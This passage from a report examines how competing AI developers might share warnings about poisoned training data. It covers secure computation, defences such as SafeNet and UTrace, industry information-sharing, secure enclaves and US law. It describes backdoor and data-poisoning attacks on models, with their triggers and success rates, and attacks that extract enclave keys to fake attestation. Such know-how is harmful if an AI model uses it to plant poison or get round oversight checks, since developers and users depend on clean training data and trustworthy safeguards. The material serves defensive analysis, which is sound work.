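Nobody has published an experiment in which a member of a signal-sharing group cheats. The nearest evidence comes from experiments on joint training, in which several organisations use MPC to train one model on all their data without showing it to one another. In these experiments, at least one organisation contributes poisoned data. A dishonest member has more power in joint training than among the four developers, because its data shapes a model that everyone uses. The four developers train separately and never train on D's documents, so D can only mislead A into discarding a good page or keeping a bad one.

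### When nobody can look at the data

Members of a joint training group can't search each other's data for poison, because MPC hides everyone's records, whether poisoned or not. *Contamination Attacks and Mitigation in Multi-Party Machine Learning* (Hayes and Ohrimenko, 2019) gave an early demonstration of the problem. In its example, several banks train a model to decide on mortgage applications. One bank alters its records so that the model learns to reject applicants of a certain race or gender. The other banks then turn these applicants away, and the dishonest bank can take them on as customers.

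They tested such attacks on three datasets, each divided among ten members. In one test, the model sorted newsgroup posts by topic, and the dishonest member added the word "Computer" to posts that it labelled as baseball. After it had altered 5% of all training posts, or half of its own share, the joint model labelled 37% of test posts containing "Computer" as baseball, up from none. On credit card records, altering the same proportion of the data raised the share of single men predicted to default from 11% to 23%.

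As a safeguard, each member of the group received the joint model only if it made fewer errors on that member's test data than a model trained on the member's data alone. The contaminated models passed this check because pooling the data still improved overall accuracy. Hayes and Ohrimenko also tried measuring accuracy separately for each label, comparing the members' data statistically, and leaving out one member at a time. They found these checks unreliable, slow or too dependent on the type of data.

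Their own defence worked better. They trained a second model to predict which member a record came from, using only the first model's output, and trained the first model to prevent this. If only one member's data links "Computer" to baseball, that link identifies the member, so the first model learns to ignore it. On census records, this weakened the attack even when the attacker controlled seven of the ten members. The defence would do nothing against a planted web page that all four developers had crawled, because the page would not distinguish one developer's data from another's.

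### Checking hidden data before using it

In *HOLMES*, Chang, Sotiraki and colleagues (2023) looked for a way to test the quality of data without revealing it. They say the only earlier technique against malicious inputs was a range check, which can reject an age of 200 but not a false but plausible one. Their protocol adds statistical tests, for example of an average or of the mix of ages and incomes in a dataset.

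Most of the work in these tests involves one member's data at a time. That member can calculate the statistics itself and give the others a zero-knowledge proof that the statistics are correct, so MPC only has to combine the results. This made simple tests more than ten times faster than the alternatives, and tests of several attributes at once up to 10,000 times faster. Members must commit to their data before they learn which tests will be run on it. A member that quits after seeing the tests must use the same data in the next run. Each test reveals only whether the data passed, although even that can be sensitive.

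The four developers could use a test like this to limit false lists. Suppose D wants to flag a newspaper's whole archive. The others could require D to attach a site name to each fingerprint and prove that no site accounts for more than 1% of its list. D could then flag only about 10,000 pages under the newspaper's real site name, and A would notice a false name whenever a page listed under it matched. But an honest developer that had caught a large spam site would fail the same test. Statistical tests also wouldn't find the poison itself, since 250 documents in a pool of billions are too few to change an average.

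*Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) extends these earlier checks by using commitments to tie a model's training, use and auditing together, so that a member can't show the auditor different data from what it trained on. SecDVA, the data-valuation protocol by Wang and colleagues, needs no joint training. But a high value is weak evidence that data is clean, because in Hayes and Ohrimenko's experiments the pooled data improved the model even though it contained poison.

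### One vote per data owner

SafeNet, the system that Chaudhari and colleagues built, limits the damage without having to find the poison:

1. Each data owner sets aside a tenth of its data for testing and trains its own model on the rest, without encryption.
2. It secret-shares the model and the test data among a few servers.
3. The servers use MPC to test every model on everyone's test data, and they exclude models with low accuracy.
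4. To classify a new input, they run the remaining models under MPC and return the label with the most votes.

In ordinary joint training, one owner's poison can influence every prediction. In SafeNet it reaches only that owner's model, which has one vote. If the leading label has *c*<sub>1</sub> votes and the runner-up has *c*<sub>2</sub>, the result survives any

*t* = ⌈(*c*<sub>1</sub> − *c*<sub>2</sub>)/2⌉ − 1

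dishonest owners, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 15 votes to 5, *t* is 4, because a fifth switched vote would produce a tie. This holds however sophisticated the poison is.

Chaudhari and colleagues used five datasets: two of handwritten characters, one of clothing pictures, one of photographs and one of census records. The table shows how often attacks by a single dishonest owner succeeded. The backdoor made the model mislabel any image with a certain pattern, while the targeted attacks aimed at particular test images.

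| Data | Attack | Ordinary joint training | SafeNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 7, 20 owners | Backdoor | 100% | 0% |
| Digits 1 and 7, 20 owners | Targeted, images that are hard to classify | 94% | 21% |
| Clothing, 10 owners | Backdoor | 100% | 0% |
| Clothing, 10 owners | Targeted, images that are easy to classify | 100% | 0% |
| Clothing, 10 owners | Targeted, images that are hard to classify | 100% | 32% |

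On the digits, the backdoor still failed completely when nine of the 20 owners were dishonest.

SafeNet also reduces the work done under MPC, because the owners train their models outside it. For a neural network on the clothing data, with protection against one malicious server out of four, the MPC part took six minutes instead of almost four hours, which is 39 times faster, and used 36 times less communication. Each prediction takes longer, 26 milliseconds instead of 3.5, because the servers have to run every owner's model. Accuracy can also suffer, especially when the owners hold very different data.

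Voting would suit the four developers because they already train separately. If all four hold a page, each can run its own detector on it and secret-share a yes or no, as in the flag count. But with only four votes, one liar could turn a three-to-one verdict into a tie, although a unanimous verdict would still keep its majority.

Voting also depends on the honest members being right. Chaudhari and colleagues' accuracy guarantee assumes that honest models make independent errors. With one dishonest member out of four, their formula requires each honest model to be wrong less than a third of the time. If a planted page fools every detector, all four votes are wrong, and no way of counting them gives the right answer.

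### Tracing a harmful output to its source

Some poisoned data will get past any check, so Rose and colleagues designed UTrace to identify afterwards who contributed it. UTrace compares gradients, which Xu and colleagues also used to value data.

1. During training, the servers save the model at regular checkpoints, along with the gradient of every training sample at each one. To save space, they keep only the part for the last layer or two and compress it, in most tests to 64 numbers.
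2. When a user reports a wrong output, the servers calculate the gradient that would teach the model to produce it.
3. They compare this with the saved gradients. A training sample *z* gets the score Σ<sub>*t*</sub> *η<sub>t</sub>* cos(*g<sub>t</sub>*(*z*), *g<sub>t</sub>*(*x*)), where *x* is the reported input with its wrong output, *g<sub>t</sub>* is the gradient at checkpoint *t* and *η<sub>t</sub>* is the learning rate. The cosine is close to 1 when both gradients would push the model in the same direction.
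4. Each owner's score is the average of its *k* highest-scoring samples. In most tests, *k* was 32.
5. The servers rank the owners and accuse any whose score is above a threshold, set to produce about 0.1% false accusations.

The fourth step keeps clean data from diluting the evidence. Suppose 50 of an owner's 5,000 samples are poisoned and score 0.9, while the rest score 0. The average over all samples is 0.009, but the average of the top 32 scores is 0.9.

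Rose and colleagues tried ten attacks on four datasets: photographs, clothing pictures, film reviews and software that might be malicious. Ten owners took part, and one to four of them were dishonest. The table gives the share of dishonest owners that UTrace accused in nine of the tests. It also covers unlearning, the method used by an earlier system called Camel. Camel makes the model forget each owner's data in turn and checks whether the wrong output disappears.

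| Data and attack | UTrace, 1 dishonest | UTrace, 4 dishonest | Unlearning, 1 dishonest | Unlearning, 4 dishonest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs: visible trigger, false labels | 99.8% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Photographs: false labels on similar images | 72% | 24% | 92% | 2% |
| Photographs: subtle changes, true labels, one target image | 50% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Photographs: subtle changes, true labels, backdoor | 35% | 0.2% | 79% | 9% |
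| Reviews: random letters as trigger | 83% | 34% | 3% | 0% |
| Reviews: a fixed sentence as trigger | 100% | 81% | 100% | 0% |
| Reviews: Biblical style as trigger | 100% | 85% | 86% | 5% |
| Malware: trigger in random features | 33% | 2% | 3% | 0% |
| Malware: trigger in influential features | 100% | 98% | 100% | 6% |

Unlearning works poorly when several owners hold the same poison, because forgetting one owner's copy leaves the others in place. Rose and colleagues prove that, in an idealised setting, even retraining from scratch without that owner's data would not help. UTrace scores each sample separately, so one copy doesn't mask another. This helps with web poison, since A and B may both hold the same planted page.

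Both methods performed poorly on photographs that the attacker had changed subtly and labelled correctly. But in the test with one target image, the owner that UTrace ranked highest was always dishonest, even when its score was below the threshold for an accusation. A ranking can therefore still give investigators a lead in such cases.

Most of the computation happens before anyone reports a problem. Preparing the gradients for the photographs took 374 hours with semi-honest security and 1,372 hours with malicious security. On a local network, each trace then took under a minute with semi-honest security and about three and a half minutes with malicious security. With long-distance network delays, these times rose to nearly two hours and just over six hours.

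The four developers could avoid nearly all of this. Each can trace a harmful output through its own corpus without encryption, then add the documents it finds to its suspicion list. Developer A could also send developer B the prompt and the harmful output, and B could search its own corpus for the cause. A would have to admit that its model produced the output, and B would have to trust that the report was genuine. UTrace also assumes that reports are honest, so someone could frame an innocent owner by inventing one.

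### A member that breaks the protocol

The dishonest owners in these experiments mostly lied about their data and otherwise followed the rules. In *Covert Attacks on Machine Learning Training in Passively Secure MPC*, Jagielski, Escudero and colleagues (2025) studied what a party could achieve by interfering with the calculation itself, in protocols built only for semi-honest parties. The interfering party could see neither the training data nor the model.

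A dishonest participant could still plant backdoors that worked 90% to 100% of the time, while overall accuracy fell by at most four percentage points. It could also make the finished model reveal far more about who was in the training data. In one test, an attacker allowed one false identification per thousand could identify 46.6% of training records, up from 0.8%. The participant could also recover training images almost exactly, but this ruined the model and so was easy to notice.

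Designers of semi-honest protocols sometimes argue that established companies won't cheat, because getting caught would harm their reputation. Jagielski and colleagues reject this argument because members would mainly notice cheating through a drop in accuracy, and several of the attacks caused almost none. A company might also accept the harm to its reputation if the stolen data was valuable enough. They recommend protocols with malicious security. Members could stop some of the attacks by applying this protection only to the softmax step, which takes less than 1% of the computation in one system.

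The experiments were simulations with small models, but the argument about reputation applies at least as strongly to signal sharing. Members of a joint training group can watch the model's accuracy, but developer A has no similar way to check matches, because a match that D has suppressed looks the same as a clean page. Malicious security also adds less work to matching than to training. It roughly doubled the time for Ling and colleagues' matching protocol, while it made UTrace's preparation take 3.7 times as long.

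### From labelled pictures to web text

Other results from joint training are harder to transfer. Most of these experiments used small classifiers and labelled data, and many of the attacks worked by attaching false labels, which isn't possible with unlabelled web pages. UTrace also starts from one clearly wrong output. A trigger phrase that produces nonsense provides such an output, but planted comments that make a model's answers slightly more favourable to one aircraft manufacturer may not.

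The poison was also far more concentrated in the UTrace tests, where it made up 1% to 5% of the training photographs, than in the largest experiment by Souly and colleagues, where it made up 0.00016% of the text. Among billions of clean documents, some will resemble a harmful output by chance, and 32 of them would be enough to give an honest developer a high score.

Even without encryption, tracing through a whole corpus with the 50 checkpoints used for photographs would require a developer to run every document through the model 50 times. For a language model that sees each document once, this is roughly 17 times the computation of the training run. At 64 numbers per document per checkpoint, the saved gradients for a pool like the one behind *Olmo 3* would fill about 120 terabytes. A developer could reduce the computation and storage by using fewer checkpoints or tracing only the pages where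 strangers can post comments.

Fine-tuning data is a better fit because the datasets are much smaller and the expected answer in each sample works much like a label. Nobody has tried UTrace on the hidden preferences that Draganov and colleagues planted in such data, and it might not find them. Rose and colleagues assume that poisoned samples push the model in the same direction as the harmful output, and they warn that an attacker may be able to design poison that doesn't.

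## What AI developers and other rivals share in practice

Six large AI developers already exchange security information, and none of the public accounts mention MPC. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed a voluntary agreement to tell one another about threats to their most advanced models. The Forum's announcement, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, lists data poisoning among the topics they may share information about.

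### The Forum's channel

The agreement covers weaknesses in models, threats such as known attackers and their methods, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The weaknesses include poisoning and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a brief from May 2026, adds that recipients may use what they learn only for listed safety and security purposes, which include improving defences against poisoning. A member could use a shared list of poisoned pages to filter its own data, but would presumably break the agreement by using the list to work out which archives a rival had collected.

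Much less is public about what members have actually exchanged, and nobody outside the Forum can tell whether it includes any poisoning data. In its *Progress Update* of February 2026, the Forum says that members have shared the kinds of information the agreement covers, and it mentions security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. Poisoning appears only as an example of what members may share. The update doesn't give the number of exchanges or describe any poisoned document passed between members. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) calls the agreement's implementation and use unclear, and *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) found very few public details of the mechanism.

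The channel may already carry other sensitive material. In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent, Alphabet, announced plans to use the Forum to share information about distillation attacks, in which someone trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one without permission. FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank that favours such cooperation, says all three companies had been targets. Rival developers similarly face a shared threat from data poisoning.

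### What an ordinary warning can do

For some attacks, a short message would work better than any matching protocol. If developer B found the web address that recurs in Hu and colleagues' poisoned documents, B could send that address to the other developers, who could then find poisoned documents that B had never held. The same is true of a trigger phrase, an expired domain that an attacker has bought, or a poisoned fine-tuning dataset.

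B can also explain how it found the problem and what its model did, so A's staff can check the claim before they discard anything. With only a match, A may not know whether to believe the claim.

The members have to trust one another with the message. The agreement can forbid them to misuse it, but they can't unlearn what they learned about B's data, and a plaintiff's lawyers could ask any of them for a copy. These risks are tolerable for a single web address, but much less so for a million uninvestigated flags, which would give rivals a sample of B's corpus. Private matching makes most sense for those flags, since B's staff can usually describe a confirmed attack in a few lines.

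Membership is a more immediate limit, because developers outside the Forum, such as xAI, can crawl the same poisoned pages without receiving the warnings members share. Publishing every warning would inform those developers, but attackers would also learn which pages to rewrite. The Forum says it intends to try sharing with other leading AI companies.

### Tests inside a secure enclave

A trusted execution environment (TEE), or secure enclave, is meant to hide data even from the machine's owner. It offers more protection than a contract and runs much faster than MPC.

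In August 2026 Google DeepMind and several partners used an enclave for what they call double-blind evaluations. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) explain in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that a developer might train its model on the test questions if evaluators hand them over, but risks losing its intellectual property if it hands over the model instead. Developers A and B would face much the same problem with A's text and B's detector.

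The partners tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models. AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, used unpublished prompts from MLCommons, which produces AI benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts to see whether the model would produce content harmful in Singapore's context. *Double Blind Evals* (2026), the technical report, says the first of these evaluations ran in an enclave in Google's cloud with an Nvidia H100 AI chip. The evaluators couldn't see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the model's responses, according to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* by OpenMined, the non-profit that makes the PySyft software they used.

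An earlier pilot in 2024 involved no real secrets. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old public model, as a stand-in for its own, and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) supplied five rows of a public biology dataset. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the process took 28 minutes, with everyone on one call. Transferring the data, running the test and returning the results took only 71 seconds. The rest was spent writing the test and getting both organisations to approve it. Rivals and their lawyers would probably need far longer, but they could approve a matching program once and reuse it for every batch.

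Trask and colleagues put the slowdown from a GPU enclave at less than 5%. With that slowdown, a small detector could still score a million pages in under an hour, compared with 62 days under MPC. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that enclave evaluations need to become much more efficient before they suit the most advanced models, but a small classifier or matching program needs far less computing power.

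### How a developer checks a distant machine

Before A sends its suspicion list to an enclave, it needs evidence of which program is running there. The process that provides this is called attestation. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, describes the general method, which the four developers could use as follows:

1. They agree on a matching program. Each developer inspects the code and calculates the hash that the finished program should have.
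2. As the machine starts, the hardware hashes each layer of software that it loads. It keeps the results, called measurements, in a tamper-evident record.
3. The hardware signs a report of the measurements. The manufacturer has certified the signing key as belonging to that particular chip, which has a secret key built into it.
4. Each developer checks the signature and the manufacturer's certificate, then compares the measurements with the values it expects.
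5. If everything agrees, the developer sends its list through an encrypted channel that ends inside the enclave. The program returns the agreed output, and the operator shuts the enclave down.

Attestation confirms that the program is the one the developers approved, but they have to find any flaws in it themselves. If the program sent a copy of every list to a fifth company and nobody noticed in the first step, attestation would still succeed.

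Encrypting the memory hides the data but not which parts of the memory the processor uses. If the program looks up each candidate in a table, the machine's operator might learn from these access patterns which candidates matched. Programmers can prevent this by making the program use the same memory locations whatever the data, though this makes it somewhat slower.

### Attacks on enclaves

In 2025 researchers disclosed TEE.fail and Battering RAM, two attacks that place a small device between a computer's memory modules and their slots. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both to a weakness in how current enclaves encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext until the key changes.

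If the matching program writes a 1 or a 0 to the same memory location after checking each candidate, someone recording the memory traffic would see only two different ciphertexts there. Since very few candidates match, the rarer ciphertext must be the 1, and its position in the sequence shows which candidate matched.

Stealing a signing key is worse, because the thief can fake the attestation. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) notes that TEE.fail can extract the key with which an Intel machine certifies its attestations. An attacker with this key could make an unprotected computer pass for an enclave, and the developers would send it their lists. The paper also demonstrates a new attack that uses only software to extract the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan server processors derive their signing keys.

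Chipmakers don't promise to stop physical attacks. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on the AMD technology used in the 2024 pilot, treats them as outside the technology's scope. *TEE Anchor* notes that machines in guarded data centres are safer because an attacker has to reach the hardware.

Guards offer little protection against the company that employs them, though. The August evaluation ran in Google's cloud, so the evaluators had to trust Google not to tamper with its machines. That may have been reasonable for a set of test prompts, but four rivals with more at stake should put the enclave in a data centre run by a company that trains no models. They could also encrypt their entries before sending them, as Abadi and colleagues do, because one successful attack could otherwise expose all four lists.

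### Rivals that have used MPC

Organisations with conflicting interests have run MPC on real data since at least 2008, when Danish farmers used it to trade the right to grow sugar beet. Danisco, the only company they sold their beet to, could otherwise have learned from their bids how well each farm was doing and used this in later negotiations.

Boston employers, who compete for the same workers and don't want to show one another what they pay, have used a web tool from Boston University to measure the area's wage gaps. Suppose two employers have payrolls of 50 and 70. The first adds a random 31 and sends 81 to the university, and the second adds a random 12 and sends 82. The Boston Women's Workforce Council, which organises the survey, receives only the random numbers. Subtracting the council's total of 43 from the university's total of 163 gives the combined payroll of 120. The university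 and the council could expose an employer's figures only by pooling what they hold.

A pilot at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) added up companies' financial losses from cyberattacks, which companies are even less willing to discuss. Each company encrypted its figures, and MIT's server added them up without being able to read them. Decrypting the totals required the companies to cooperate.

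| Computation | Data | Who ran it | Who learned what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish beet auction, 2008 | Bids from about 1,200 farmers | Danisco, the growers' association and a research project, with one server each | The market price, which decided who traded |
| Boston wage survey, 2017 | Pay of about 167,000 employees at 114 employers | Boston University and the council | The public learned averages |
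| MIT cyber-loss pilot, 2020 | Losses from 49 incidents at six large companies | MIT, with the companies holding the decryption key jointly | The companies and the public learned combined figures |

These cases show that cautious organisations will put real secrets into MPC. But the results were prices, averages and totals, which reveal little about any one participant, whereas the four developers need an answer about each page. The participants also had less reason to lie than the developers do. A farmer had to honour his bid, and an employer gained little by falsifying its data because the published averages didn't name it.

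Public examples of competitors matching individual records are much harder to find. Arpaci and colleagues matched network addresses across Canadian institutions, but they used recorded logs rather than a live service. xDup was tested on altered voter records. Google has used private matching with advertisers, who are its customers.

In all three MPC cases in the table, academic researchers supplied the technology and helped run it. AI developers have plenty of their own cryptographers, but they too may need an outsider whom none of them sees as a competitor.

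### Reasons to hold back

Even with a perfect protocol, each developer might prefer to let the others investigate. Suppose that investigating a suspicious dataset costs $100,000 and would save each of the four developers $40,000 in expected damage. Together they would save $160,000, $60,000 more than the investigation costs, but any developer that paid for it alone would lose $60,000. If all four reason this way, none of them investigates, and they have no findings to share.

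The Cyber Threat Alliance, through which competing security companies exchange intelligence, requires its members to contribute a minimum amount. A minimum is harder to enforce when lists are private, because D could meet it with random strings. The developers could use MPC to count how many of each member's flags had matched another member's candidates over a year, and require any member with no matches to explain why. But D could also raise its count by copying other developers' flags or listing popular harmless pages, so the developers would still need to inspect a sample of flags.

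Developers may also fear admitting that poison got into their training data. If D found a page only after its model misbehaved, D's flag is evidence that it trained on the page. Mixing such pages with ones D caught before training partly hides this, because a match doesn't show A which kind of page it has found. Hiding who flagged a page also helps, though not much in a group of four. A detailed warning through the Forum hides less, because its most useful part may be the description of what went wrong.

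The company that receives a match also takes on a risk. If A keeps the page and its model later harms a customer, the customer's lawyers could argue that A had been warned. A match on a pirated book would also be a record that A held a copy. A cautious legal department might therefore prefer not to check for matches. The Forum says that sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear legal liability, regulatory penalties or competitive harm. It recommends that governments avoid rules under which sharing a warning automatically creates a duty to file an incident report.

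### US law in December 2026

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, including some exchanges of commercially sensitive information. Felstead argues that the mere possibility of an investigation can deter AI companies from even lawful cooperation on safety. Anthropic asked US regulators in 2024 to clarify what the law allows. Chris Meserole, who runs the Forum, was still asking for guidance on antitrust and export controls in June 2026, when he testified to Congress in *The AI Security Landscape*.

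In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that sharing cybersecurity information was unlikely to break antitrust law. But FDD notes an exception for information that could reveal important business details or affect prices. A list of the archives a developer had bought might well fall under that exception.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives stronger protection. It shields companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share signs of a cyber threat with the government or with one another (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). The act expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since extended it for short periods. One extension ran to 30 September 2026, and the current one ends on 11 December (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*,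 2026).

The protection is therefore in force as of 5 December 2026 and has six days left. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend it through 2035 as part of the annual defence bill, according to DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026). Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, has blocked a long renewal that doesn't include limits on government pressure over online speech.

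The uncertainty matters more for a new scheme than for an established one. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, told Roll Call that he had seen little change in existing sharing, but that the law's status may have discouraged organisations from starting or expanding it. He also thinks the Act's definitions could cover much of what AI companies need, though he would like Congress to update them. A court might not regard some poisoning as a cyber threat, because someone who posts a misleading comment on a public page hasn't broken into anything.

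In July 2025, the Trump administration also proposed a sharing centre for the AI industry, the AI-ISAC. Similar centres already serve sectors such as finance and water. In February 2026, however, an official described the plan as a "pre-decisional memo", according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. The official told Cybersecurity Dive there was no timeline, and the government has not publicly launched the centre since.

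Other federal groups have appeared since. In July 2026 the White House set up a group for AI developers and providers of essential services to share software vulnerabilities (Claims Journal, *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says*, 2026). In October President Trump announced a task force on AI security (Geller, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, 2026). Neither announcement included a way to compare training data. Meserole would prefer the government to strengthen existing channels, including his own organisation's, rather than build new ones.

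### What cryptography changes

MPC would help most with the antitrust concern about sensitive business information. If A learns only which of its own candidates B has flagged, it learns far less about B's purchases than it would from B's whole list. The developers could show regulators the ideal functionality, which states exactly what each company receives.

But antitrust law also covers what companies do together. If the four largest buyers of training text all dropped the same publisher because of shared flags, the publisher might accuse them of a boycott. The developers would be safer if each decided for itself what to do about a match and kept a record of its reasons. Encryption could make their defence harder, because nobody could read the exchanged messages to check that the flags concerned poison. Cryptographic commitments to the lists would let an auditor check this later.

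MPC keeps other companies from holding copies of developer A's suspicion list, but a court can still order A to produce it. It is also unclear whether the 2015 Act would protect the exchange of secret shares, from which the recipient can learn nothing until someone combines them. The developers could ask for guidance before they build anything, and Congress could settle the question if it rewrites the Act's definitions.
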